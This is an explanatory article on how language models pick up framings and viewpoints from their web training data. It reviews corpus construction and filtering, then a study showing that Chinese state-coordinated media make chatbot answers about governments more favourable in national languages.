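# How language models absorb viewpoints from web text, and what dataset filtering can and cannot remove

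## How web text becomes a model's vocabulary and point of view

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. It learns to do this from its corpus, the body of text on which a developer trains it. For most models, most of this text comes from the open web, where ministries, newspapers, churches, shops, political parties and individuals wrote it for their own purposes and in their own words. The model learns grammar and facts from the corpus, and it also learns framings, which are the words, emphasis and assumptions people choose when describing a matter, as distinct from the facts they state. Framing transfer occurs when a framing passes from the training text into a model's answers without the developer intending it.

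Absorbed viewpoints are a practical problem for developers building a model for a single country or culture, because they usually rely on other people's corpora or finished models. How far they can exclude a framing depends on how models learn it, which is largely from how often words occur.

### Tokens and training stages

Before training, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, or single characters. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from the smallest units and repeatedly merges the two neighbours that most often occur together, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. The list of tokens is therefore a rough record of the corpus. In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) inspect a Chinese corpus by training a tokenizer on a small sample of it and examining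 the merged strings. They cite OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024), many of whose longest Chinese tokens were phrases associated with spam, pornography, gambling or scams. OpenAI presumably did not want these tokens, which probably arose because the phrases were frequent in its training text.

Training begins with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a huge corpus. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the typical size of the training data at between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it. Others may build their own models on it, sometimes through continued pretraining, which is further training of the same kind, usually with text in one language or field. Post-training comes later and uses far less text. In this stage, the base model learns from chosen examples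 or ratings to behave as an assistant that answers questions. Finally, a developer can give the deployed model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precede the user's first message.

### Why a model reproduces the ratios in its corpus

During pretraining, the software adjusts the model's internal numbers so as to make one quantity as small as possible, the next-token loss:

L = −Σ log p(x_t | x_<t)

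Here x_t is the token at position t, x_<t stands for the tokens before it, and p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The sum runs over the whole corpus. A token that the model gave a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and one that it gave a probability near 0 adds a lot. With the tokenizer used in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026), a model that gives every token equal probability has an average loss of about 10.8 per token, which corresponds to a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

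Nothing in the formula refers to truth, to balance or to the developer's wishes. Take an invented example. A hundred texts in one language report the same event in much the same sentence, and 70 of them call it by term A ("the uprising", say) and 30 by term B ("the riots"). If the model gives A the probability q and B the rest, its average loss at that word is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is zero at q = 0.7, where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q). The loss there is 0.61, using natural logarithms. It would be 0.69 for an even-handed model with q = 0.5 and 0.76 for an overconfident one with q = 0.9. If a developer who prefers B made the model favour that term by 70 to 30, the loss would be 0.95, and further training on the same texts would push the model back towards A. The same holds for any number of alternatives. If p is the frequency of each continuation in the corpus and q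 is the model's probability for it, the average loss exceeds its minimum by Σ p log(p/q), which is zero only when p and q are equal for every continuation.

The frequencies depend on the text that comes before. Suppose 50 of the hundred texts are news reports, 45 of which use A, and the other 50 are forum posts, 25 of which do. The total is still 70, but a model that can tell the two kinds of text apart will write A with 90% probability in the style of a news report and 50% in the style of a forum post. An assistant's style is usually closer to that of a news report. If the developer sets the model to always choose the most likely token, A appears in all its answers in that style, even though a tenth of the news reports used B.

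Real models only approximate this ideal because they have limited capacity, see many phrasings only once, and have their probabilities shifted by post-training. Researchers still rely on the correspondence between a model's output and its training data. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) had each of several models generate 100,000 texts and used the mix of languages in the output to estimate the mix in the undisclosed training data. By that estimate, the models' corpora contain a much higher proportion of English than the web archive from which most open corpora come.

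### Word choice, associations and stance

Word choice is the most obvious thing a model can absorb from web text, and it need not be political. For example, *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) audits six common pretraining corpora, including Wikipedia, for a tilt towards American English.

Models also learn to associate certain people, places and things with one another, and these associations can be lopsided even where every word is neutral. For example, Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, gave models sentences in which only an Arab name or dish made sense and measured how often the models preferred a Western one.

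Stance is the position a text takes on whom to hold responsible, what to treat as settled, and whose account to give first. Although no single token expresses it, a model can lower its training loss by learning to track it. A passage that begins by blaming one side tends to keep blaming that side, so a model that continues it the same way predicts the text more accurately.

A model's stance is worth distinguishing from its vocabulary because a developer can change one and leave the other. For example, an assistant that has learned in post-training to present both sides may write that observers disagree on whether the uprising was justified. That sentence is neutral in stance, but it still uses "uprising" rather than a word like "riot".

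### How a developer assembles a web corpus

The 70 and the 30 are counts in the corpus, which can differ a good deal from counts on the web because of how developers turn web text into a corpus.

Most of the raw material comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a non-profit of the same name has collected since 2008. The June 2026 crawl holds 2.10 billion pages from 33.6 million registered domains (Common Crawl, 2026). The archive lacks pages behind a login, including much of social media. Many of the captured pages are also of little use for training. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that 58% of page captures since 2019 yield at least 500 characters of clean text. Common Crawl lists C4, OSCAR, MADLAD-400, RefinedWeb and FineWeb among the corpora that developers have derived from the archive, and several of these recur throughout the research on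 what models absorb.

*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes one such derivation in detail. The team, mostly at the AI company Hugging Face, took 96 snapshots of Common Crawl from 2013 to 2024. They dropped pages whose addresses were on a blocklist of adult sites and extracted the plain text from the rest. They then sorted the documents with a language identifier, a small program that guesses a text's language from short runs of characters. About 40% were identified as English and belong to the older, English-only FineWeb. The team built FineWeb2 from the other 60%, with a separate set for each language.

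The next step was deduplication, which finds clusters of nearly identical documents and keeps one from each. If a government's news agency distributes a report and 500 sites reprint it, full deduplication leaves one copy, so the model sees that wording once instead of 500 times. But developers seldom remove every duplicate. Penedo and colleagues recorded the size of each cluster and then repeated some documents up to ten times, because moderately duplicated text passed their quality filters more often than unique text did. In *HPLT 3.0* (2025), Oepen, Arefev and colleagues in the European project HPLT removed duplicates across the whole collection for most languages, but only within each crawl for English, Russian and Chinese, to save computation. A Russian page that stayed online for years can therefore appear in that corpus many times.

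The last step removes documents that look like poor text, using rules on features such as length, repetition and punctuation. The amount of text left varies greatly between languages. The table shows the shares of Common Crawl pages and of the world's speakers, both from *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), and the number of documents that Penedo and colleagues kept.

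| Language | Common Crawl pages (%) | World's speakers (%) | FineWeb2 documents (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1 | 18.5 | in FineWeb instead |
| Russian | 6.5 | 3.1 | 699 |
| German | 5.7 | 1.6 | 496 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 | 636 (Mandarin) |
| Japanese | 5.6 | 1.5 | 400 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.8 | 441 |
| French | 4.4 | 3.8 | 360 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 | 62 (Standard Arabic) |

Ukrainian has 53 million documents in FineWeb2, about one for every thirteen in Russian. The low figure for Chinese seems to reflect what the crawl collected more than how much Chinese is on the web. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism*, a set of estimates from an observatory of languages on the internet, puts Chinese at 19% of all web pages, nearly level with English at 20%.

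Even the share of English in a web dataset depends on who processes the text. English makes up 55% of the tokens in HPLT 3.0, which has about 30 trillion tokens and is probably the largest open multilingual collection. Oepen and colleagues put the share at 78% for FineWeb and FineWeb2 together and 38% for Google's MADLAD-400. Datasets in a single language can differ even more. Zhang and colleagues classed 83% of the tokens that they examined in the Chinese part of OSCAR as pollution, mostly pornographic, against 0.5% in WuDao, a more heavily curated Chinese corpus. They counted only tokens of three or more characters, which leaves out most ordinary Chinese words, so these figures overstate the share of bad text, but the gap between the two corpora is still informative.

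### Text in one language, answers in another

So far the example has assumed a single language. But a developer who wants a clean Ukrainian model needs to worry about text in other languages too, because a model doesn't keep its languages separate. There are at least two reasons for this.

Names, numbers, computer code and borrowed words often look the same in several languages, particularly those with a common script. Because a model uses one tokenizer for all of them, the languages share tokens, and what the model learns about a token in one language affects how it uses that token in another, sometimes unhelpfully. Naous and Xu found that models had more trouble with Arab names and places in Arabic when the same strings of letters also occurred often in Farsi, Urdu or other languages that use the Arabic script.

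The other reason is that models tend to represent sentences with the same meaning in similar ways, whatever their language. A model turns each stretch of text into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and researchers call the similarity of these lists across languages alignment. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that the alignment of whole sentences mostly survived without documents that contain two languages. They trained small models from scratch on 60 billion tokens of English and as many of French, German or Spanish, with and without the roughly 2% of documents that mixed English with the other language. Without those documents, the average translation score on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, fell from 22.3 to 9.8. Putting back only the documents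 with actual translations raised it to 20.2. Removing all the mixed-language documents changed scores on tests of understanding and reasoning by at most 4%.

Part of that stability is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model trained on 60 billion tokens of French can answer many French questions without any help from English. The tests that put the passage in one language and the question in another are more informative, and scores on those fell by only about 10% on average. The earlier *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) reported a larger drop, from 0.66 to 0.43 on a measure of alignment, after removing documents that switch between languages. The two experiments disagree about how much mixed text contributes, but in both, considerable alignment remained without it.

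Both experiments establish a channel through which a framing could pass from one language to another, such as from Russian text into a Ukrainian answer. Neither measured framings, so they don't show how much passes through. The sharing is also incomplete, so a model's answers to the same question can still differ in content between two languages, which is called the prompt-language effect.

### "English-only" corpora that contain other languages

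Developers long presented models such as Meta's RoBERTa and Google's T5 as trained on English alone, so their ability to handle other languages seemed puzzling. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, attributed it partly to non-English text in the training data. They ran a language identifier over every line of five supposedly English corpora and a large sample of a sixth, and found between 300,000 and 406 million non-English tokens in each. Such text made up only 0.78% of RoBERTa's training data and 0.22% of T5's corpus, C4, which had already been filtered to remove other languages.

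The language identifier also made mistakes. Blevins and Zettlemoyer read 200 flagged lines from each corpus and found that more than a quarter of those from a collection of stories were English, often snippets of dialogue. Most flagged lines across the corpora were foreign, however. RoBERTa labelled parts of speech better in languages that had more text in its corpus (a rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.67, depending on the model's size). Blevins and Zettlemoyer did not retrain a model on verified English to test whether the foreign text caused this, and they doubted that anyone could produce a verified English corpus at scale.

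Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) ran part of the missing experiment a year later, in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*. They studied PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and a deliberately multilingual corpus of 780 billion tokens. PaLM could translate, although Google had not deliberately included translations. They found that 1.4% of the training passages contained both English and another language, and that 0.34% contained at least one sentence together with its translation. That came to more than 30 million sentence pairs across 44 languages. When they removed the pairs and trained smaller versions, a model with one billion parameters lost 7.4 BLEU points in translating into English from the best-represented languages. A model with eight billion parameters still lost two to three points in several conditions.

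Shao and colleagues' 2026 measurement of 2% shows that newer corpora are no purer, although the methods differ too much for an exact comparison. In their samples, 2.8% of documents were bilingual in the English–German corpus, 2.4% in the English–French and 1.6% in the English–Spanish.

Contamination is often far worse in smaller languages. Penedo and colleagues at first collected two terabytes of text in Dagbani, a language with about a million native speakers and little presence online, but most of it was English and German. Native or fluent speakers who checked samples of HPLT 3.0 found that roughly 66 to 75% of the documents in the Bosnian set were in another language, mostly Serbian, because the language identifier had no category for Serbian in Latin script. A Bosnian model trained on that set would learn largely from Serbian writing, including the framings Serbian writers use.

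### Filters and their errors

A filter is any rule or classifier that removes documents from a corpus before training. The language identifier is a filter, for example. A developer who wants to exclude a viewpoint has to use the same few kinds of tools.

A domain list, such as FineWeb2's blocklist of adult sites, removes or admits everything from certain web addresses. This takes little computation and is easy to explain, but it misses the same text on unlisted sites. A keyword list filters pages by the words they contain. *MiniLingua* (2025), which describes a small model for European languages, used a multilingual list of obscene terms in this way. Zhang and colleagues point out that such lists become outdated as usage changes. They also handle euphemisms badly. For example, on Chinese pornographic sites "old driver" means someone who knows where to find the material. Political framings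 are also hard to filter by keyword because critics of a term have to use it too.

Heuristic rules filter documents by form, regardless of subject. A common one requires at least two very frequent English words, such as "the" or "with". In the sample of Common Crawl that Mohri and colleagues used, this rule alone kept 50.4% of the text, and a rule against excessive repetition kept 45.3%. A classifier is trained on examples of wanted and unwanted documents, then scores new ones. When Mohri and colleagues added deduplication and such a classifier to the heuristics, 2.1% of the original text remained. Developers first built these quality classifiers for English, and *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes how they were extended to other languages. According to *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025), the team behind the open model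 Apertus trained its own classifiers to find toxic text in nine languages.

The most discerning filter is a large language model that reads and rates each document, but it also takes the most compute. Few developers have enough to run one over a whole corpus, so developers tend to apply a simpler filter first. Shao and colleagues did this to find bilingual documents. A quick statistical test narrowed the corpus to 5%, and a 70-billion-parameter model then read those candidates and confirmed that about two fifths were bilingual.

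Two numbers describe how well any of these works. Recall is the share of unwanted documents that the filter catches, and the false positive rate is the share of acceptable documents that it removes by mistake. Both can look excellent while the filter does a poor job, because unwanted documents are usually rare. Suppose that they make up 0.5% of a corpus of one million, which is the top of the range that *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) gives for state media of all kinds in English FineWeb. A filter with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 1% catches 4,500 of the 5,000 unwanted documents, and it also throws out 9,950 acceptable ones. Only 31% of what it removes deserved removal. Penedo and colleagues express the relation as a formula for precision, the share of selected documents that are correctly selected, where x is the true share of the documents sought:

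precision = x · recall / (x · recall + (1 − x) · false positive rate)

They needed it for small languages, where the identifier selects documents to keep. Adding a further check raised precision from 2.1% to 27% in the set for Gilaki, a language spoken in northern Iran.

The unwanted documents a filter misses matter more for framing transfer than the wanted ones it removes, as the example of the hundred texts shows. If the developer prefers term B and filters out texts that use A, with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate, seven texts with A and 27 with B remain. Loss is now lowest when the model gives A a probability of about 21%, down from 70%. To bring that probability below 1% at the same false positive rate, the filter would need a recall of more than 99.6%.

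## Chinese state media in multilingual corpora and chatbot answers

China is a convenient place to study framing transfer because the state writes some of the country's news. The Communist Party's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts that they have to print, and researchers can trace the wording. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues looked for this wording in a web corpus and then for its influence on commercial chatbots. They call the material state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government scripts or curates, whoever publishes it. They avoid the word "propaganda" because people also use it to discredit media they dislike.

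The researchers used two collections. One contains 530,694 articles published in party and commercial newspapers between 2012 and 2022, which some of the team had traced to government scripts in an earlier project. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought". The technology company Alibaba developed it, reportedly with the Publicity Department.

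The paper contains six studies and accepts that none of them is decisive alone. It argues that state control of the media explains all six results better than anything else does. The strength of that argument depends on how well each study supports it, and on whether another explanation could account for several of the results at once.

### State wording in a web corpus

The first study uses CulturaX, an open corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens made from versions of C4 and OSCAR. Its Chinese part has 189 million documents. Waight and colleagues compared these with the state-coordinated articles by counting the five-word sequences that they had in common. If no sequence repeats within a document, their measure, cosine similarity, comes to

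similarity = s / √(m · n)

where m and n are the numbers of five-word sequences in the two documents and s is the number that occur in both. They counted a pair as a match from 0.2 upwards, so an article and a web page with 400 sequences each would need to share 80. Two people writing independently seldom produce that much identical text. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs with a similarity between 0.2 and 0.3, and judged 86% and 95% of them respectively to involve copying, either from each other or from a common source.

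About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part. The share was much higher among documents about Chinese politics, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword (such as a leader's name or "Party Congress"), while documents on soccer or the weather stayed close to the average. The higher figures matter more for a chatbot's answers, because much of the training text relevant to a question about Xi Jinping repeats official wording.

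Documents matching state media outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia's domain by 41 to 1. As a comparison of texts, that ratio is probably too high, because deduplication may have dropped Wikipedia pages and kept copies from other sites, which don't count towards Wikipedia's total. When Waight and colleagues searched for the text of 745,640 Wikipedia articles in the same way as for state media, 0.13% of the corpus matched, which makes the ratio about 12 to 1.

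Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news domain. The ten domains with the most matches include Xinhua, the state news agency, and a news site owned by the Party's Beijing committee, but also a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Most of the matched pages share only passages with a state-coordinated article and contain other material too, which is probably why so much of the wording survived deduplication in CulturaX. Waight and colleagues conclude that crawlers pick up some scripts directly from the newspapers, but that official phrases more often arrive after spreading across the Chinese internet.

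Counting state media by web address therefore finds far less of it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* used this method and put state media at only 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb2. Taking 12% of the 1.64% in CulturaX gives the same 0.2%, though the exact agreement is partly luck, since the two teams used different corpora and different lists of sites. The gap of about eight to one between the two methods is still a concern for developers who plan to filter by domain.

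### Phrases that commercial models can complete

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their corpora, so outsiders can't search them for scripted articles. However, models can sometimes reproduce passages that occurred many times in their training text, which allows an indirect test. Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated media from the rest of CulturaX, and about as many that were typical of the rest. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared its continuation with the real one. A phrase counted as memorized if the number of character edits needed to turn one into the other was less than 40% of the number of characters in the longer one.

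Three GPT and two Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as high a rate as for the ordinary ones. The state phrases were probably no easier to guess. Many of the memorized ones are chains of party slogans, such as one that runs from "Xi Jinping Thought" through the "Four Consciousnesses" to the "Four Confidences", but the ordinary phrases were formulaic too, often disclaimers that websites attach to republished articles. Waight and colleagues also estimated the entropy of both sets, which measures how uncertain the words are, and found that it was higher for the state phrases.

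The rates are a poor guide to how much state media the models saw. The team chose phrases that a model was likely to have memorized, and models can recite only a small part of their training text (about 1% for GPT-J, an older open model, according to an estimate the paper cites). Completing a slogan also doesn't show that a model's answers favor the state, because the model could have learned the slogan from critical essays that quote it.

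### Adding state news to a model

The best way to test whether Chinese state media in the training data changes a model's answers would be to train the same large model with and without it. That would cost far too much, so Waight and colleagues instead continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters. It had seen very little Chinese text and so, presumably, hardly any Chinese state media.

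They trained one version of the model on scripted news and a second on unscripted news from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripts by broad topic, year and length. They trained a third on general Chinese web text, after removing anything that resembled state-coordinated media. All three versions and the original model then had the same short post-training on about 6,700 instructions, mostly in English, so that they could answer questions.

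At ten points during training, GPT-4o compared the answers that each version and the original model gave to 144 questions about China. The win rate is the share of questions on which the altered model gave the answer more favourable to China, so 50% would mean no overall change. With scripted news, the win rate in Chinese reached almost 80% after only 6,400 training examples. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but less so. The table paraphrases answers to two of the questions, both asked in Chinese, after 64,000 examples.

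| Text added | "Is China an autocracy?" | "Are Chinese local elections fair and just?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government | To a certain extent |
| General web text | Yes, led by the Communist Party | Yes, under a multi-party system |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it has a hybrid system | Yes, but the government may influence results |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy | Yes, and the government punishes misconduct |

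The answers on autocracy fit the pattern well. The answers on elections fit it less well, because the model trained on general web text also praised the elections and wrongly said that China has a multi-party system. The evidence for the pattern comes from the averages, and single answers only illustrate it.

The most informative comparison is between scripted and other state-controlled news, because newspapers under the same government published both. But the articles were matched so coarsely that two paired articles could both concern local politics and still be about quite different things. If scripts deal more often with the Party's leaders and institutions than other news on the same broad topic does, part of the difference comes from their subject rather than their framing.

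Training on scripted news in simplified characters, the script of mainland China, also made answers more favourable in traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan and Hong Kong), Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. That order follows the number of tokens each shares with simplified Chinese. Traditional Chinese is weak evidence that shared tokens are the reason, because it is the same language in another script. Japanese is better evidence because it is a different language that uses many of the same characters. Vietnamese, which has borrowed many Chinese words but writes them in Latin letters, was among the less affected languages, along with Russian and Spanish. English answers also changed somewhat. A developer in Taiwan therefore can't assume that mainland framings in simplified Chinese text will affect only answers in that script.

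The experiment uses a small model trained on added text as a stand-in for a commercial one. Its 6,400 examples, at most 512 tokens each, total no more than 3.3 million tokens, which is tiny compared with an ordinary pretraining corpus. The order of training probably explains much of why the effect appeared so quickly. The text a model sees last tends to influence it most, and here the state news came after everything except the post-training. The same researchers urge caution for this reason in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article for general readers. In the paper, they present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism and say they do not know how closely it resembles commercial training.

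The researchers repeated the experiment on the newer Llama 3.1 8B and got much the same result. When they translated the post-training instructions into Chinese, the scripted news had a weaker effect on answers in Chinese. Commercial developers post-train their models much more thoroughly and in many languages, so the effect in their models could well be smaller.

### The same question in Chinese and in English

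If Chinese text mainly influences Chinese answers, a commercial model that learned from state-coordinated media should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Outsiders can test for this prompt-language effect without seeing the corpus. Waight and colleagues put each question to a model in both languages. They then translated each answer into the other language, so that a judge could compare the pair in one language without knowing which answer came from which prompt. They measured how often the judge found the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the country, institution or leader in question.

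In the first test, whose design the team had registered in advance, nine research assistants judged answers from GPT-3.5. For 70 prompts about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For 191 prompts about other countries, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is no different from guessing. The second result makes it unlikely that GPT-3.5 is more positive about politics whenever it writes in Chinese.

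A larger test used 828 questions about six countries, and language models judged the answers. For questions about China, the share was 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. Several models' answers about Russia and North Korea were also more favorable in Chinese, perhaps because Chinese state media cover those countries more favorably. Answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern.

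Language models are questionable judges, especially here, where GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Opus judged the Claude models. Three research assistants therefore labelled a sample of the pairs, and the team used their majority verdicts to correct the estimates statistically. The corrected estimates were close to the originals, and the purely human test also gave a result in the same direction, so errors by the model judges are unlikely to have produced the result.

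More seriously, the measure records only which answer is more favourable, not by how much. A model whose Chinese answers were warmer by one adjective every time would score 100%. Opus's higher share may therefore reflect a more consistent difference between its answers than Sonnet's, not a larger one.

The measure also can't show whether the Chinese answer is too kind or the English one too harsh. *State media control influences LLMs just look at George Washington*, a flyingpenguin blog post, makes the related objection that the paper's criteria for state influence apply equally to American narratives in English-language sources. Waight and colleagues defend English as a reasonable baseline because it dominates the training corpora. That is a reason to expect English answers to be less sensitive to Chinese text, but it doesn't make them neutral. The objection doesn't undermine the difference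 between the languages, but it does mean the percentages can't be read as measures of how far the answers are from the truth.

Researchers wrote the questions for these tests, and few people ask a chatbot questions such as whether the National People's Congress is a rubber stamp. The team therefore examined WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who received free access in exchange for their transcripts. They estimate that 1.7% of its Chinese-language conversations open with a prompt about Chinese politics. Of 98 such prompts they read, 29 asked for information or an opinion and 46 asked ChatGPT to write something, typically for school or work. A framing can therefore end up in a student's essay even if the student never asked for an opinion.

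They then repeated the comparison with 822 WildChat prompts that mention Xi Jinping or the Communist Party and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All four commercial models were again more favourable in Chinese, so the result doesn't depend on the researchers' choice of questions. However, WildChat's users are not a representative sample, and many of its conversations come from the same people.

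A model can favour a government without repeating its falsehoods. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports on a test in which the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked about false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the narratives and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. Fact-checkers publish rebuttals of specific false claims, and developers can train a model to be careful with those claims. But a sentence that credits the Party with "serving the people" contains no such claim, so fact-checkers have little to rebut.

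DeepSeek-R1 gave a more favourable answer than GPT-4o to 99% of the prompts about China, whether in Chinese or English. DeepSeek must comply with China's rules for domestic developers, so its model's answers could reflect direct control as well as the web text the model was trained on. OpenAI and Anthropic are not subject to those rules, so the prompt-language effect in their models is better evidence of framing transfer.

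### Press freedom in 37 countries

The Chinese results alone can't show whether media control matters in general or whether the effect is specific to China. For the last study, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, so each country's media probably supply much of the political text in that language. They asked four models about 134 questions per country about the country itself, its institutions and its leaders, in both the national language and English. They compared the results with the countries' rankings in Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

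The less free a country's press, the more often the models answered more favourably in its own language than in English. For the countries with the freest press, a group of Nordic and Baltic states, the Claude models' answers hardly differed between the two languages, while the GPT models' answers tended to be slightly less favourable in the national language.

This is a correlation across countries that differ in many other ways. The group with the least press freedom consists of India, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan, Türkiye and Vietnam. These countries are poorer than Sweden or Norway, and some of their languages have little text online, which could make a model's answers blander or more formal. The paper acknowledges that the study is correlational and reports several checks. The study left out languages that GPT-4o translated badly. It also asked the same kinds of questions about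 the United States and China, where a general tendency to be polite in Turkmen or Urdu should also have shown up. It generally did not find the same pattern, though answers about China were somewhat more favourable in the languages of less free countries. Replacing English with Spanish or Chinese as the baseline changed the pattern only for Claude Sonnet, and only with Chinese. The study also tried other measures of censorship and media freedom from the research project V-Dem.

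These checks make poor translation and general politeness unlikely as complete explanations. They don't exclude a cause specific to writing about one's own rulers, such as a custom of deference or the government's genuine popularity. But in a country that jails its critics, it's hard to separate deference and apparent popularity from control of the media.

### Results for newer models

According to Good Authority, the paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and by then the companies had retired most of the models the team had tested. The team therefore repeated much of the work on newer models, including GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's latest. It published these results on a companion website, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, rather than in the *Nature* article.

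Across 38 countries, lower press freedom was still associated with more favourable answers in the national language relative to English (a correlation of −0.89). If this is the ordinary linear coefficient, press freedom statistically accounts for about 79% of the variation between countries (0.89 squared). Every current model in the comparison was also still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

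The newer models completed the distinctive phrases much more often than the older ones. But their rates rose for ordinary web text as well as for state media, probably because larger models memorize more of everything. The increase doesn't show that developers now train on a larger share of state media.

The team also ranked nine models by comparing their answers in pairs, much as chess ratings rank players by their wins and losses. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked as the most favourable to China in both languages, and in English it used official expressions such as "whole-process people's democracy".

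The replication extends the phrase completions, the Chinese–English comparison and the country study to newer systems. It adds two more years of correlations, but the causal evidence still comes from small Llama models.

### Ordinary Chinese text as a rival explanation

People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English do. A model trained on text from both groups would then show the prompt-language effect even if officials had never scripted an article. This is the most important alternative to the state-media explanation because it would account for most of the results from commercial models.

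In Waight and colleagues' continued-pretraining experiment, scripted news shifted the model further than general web text did. This shows that state-coordinated text has an influence of its own, but not that it produces most of the gap in a commercial model. General web text also made answers more favourable, and about 98% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX did not match the state-coordinated collections. Ordinary pages could therefore have the larger total effect, even if each has a much weaker effect than a scripted page.

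The country study is a better answer, because Swedish and Norwegian prompts don't produce more favourable answers about Sweden and Norway, as they should if ordinary attachment to one's country were enough. Something that varies with press freedom has to be involved. Waight and colleagues mention a further possibility, supported by other research, that competition between free media creates a demand for negative news. In that case, part of the pattern comes from negative coverage by free media, in addition to the effect of press control.

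Calling the unmatched Chinese text "ordinary" is also a problem, because it was mostly written under the same censorship as the newspapers. Even a perfect separation of scripted from unscripted text would not isolate the text that was free of state influence.

### How coordination and censorship combine

Coordination increases favourable text and censorship reduces critical text. Since a model learns the proportions in its corpus, the two effects multiply. If a corpus starts with equal numbers of favourable and critical passages about a government, and the state doubles the favourable ones by distributing scripts, the ratio of favourable to critical passages becomes 2 to 1. If the state instead deletes four fifths of the critical passages, the ratio becomes 5 to 1. If it does both, the ratio becomes 10 to 1, and a model that matches its corpus will continue favourably 91% of the time. In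 general, multiplying favourable text by a and leaving a share r of the critical text multiplies the ratio by a/r.

Now suppose a developer finds and removes every scripted passage. The odds fall from 10:1 to 5:1, and the model still takes the favourable direction 83% of the time, because a filter can't restore what the censors deleted. To get back to even odds, the developer would have to add critical text from elsewhere or remove favourable text that nobody scripted. The numbers are invented, but the same limit would apply with any others, however good the filter's recall.

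Online encyclopedias are one place where the deletions matter. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) draws on earlier work by Yang and Roberts, who also co-wrote the *Nature* paper. They compared Baidu Baike, a heavily censored Chinese encyclopedia, with Chinese Wikipedia, which is uncensored but blocked in mainland China. Developers commonly use both as training text. A filter cannot detect a fact that editors had to leave out of Baidu Baike, because there is no wording to detect.

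Critical or independent text can also disappear without a censor, when broadcasters protect their work from AI companies by telling web crawlers to stay away. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* reports that outlets under editorial control supplied 39% of the state-media pages in English FineWeb in 2013 and 93% in 2025, with independent public broadcasters supplying the rest. The sharp rise since late 2024 came mainly from publishers turning crawlers away, which independent outlets did much more than controlled ones. The percentages above apply 2025 classifications to every year, but the controlled share also rises under the 2022 classifications, from 33% to 82%. State media made up 0.19% of the English pages in 2025, so the change hardly affects English text as a whole.

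Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence a model most when it produces a lot of text, repeats its key phrases consistently, and writes in a language with little other text and few speakers elsewhere. Chinese state media meet the first two conditions but only partly meet the third, because there is a lot of other Chinese text on the web and many people write in Chinese outside the mainland. Smaller languages are more exposed. State media of all kinds supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb2, 7.8% of the Belarusian and 6.8% of the Khmer, and most of those pages come from outlets under editorial control.

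State media can influence language models without any government intending it. Good Authority reports no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence the models' output, although the researchers expect them to try. China's government now plans to produce high-quality training data and export it, according to Wang (2026) in *El régimen chino quiere moldear a su medida los modelos*, an article in the Argentine newspaper *La Nación*. A cheaper method is to fill websites with text for crawlers and chatbots to find, and the best-known examples are from Russia.

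## Russian-language answers about the war in Ukraine

The wording of a chatbot's answer about the war in Ukraine can come from several sources. The model may have learned it from its training corpus. Many chatbots also search the web after a user asks a question and give the model the pages they find, a step called retrieval, so the wording may come from a page that was not in the training corpus. The developer may also have imposed the wording through post-training, a system prompt or a separate program that checks answers.

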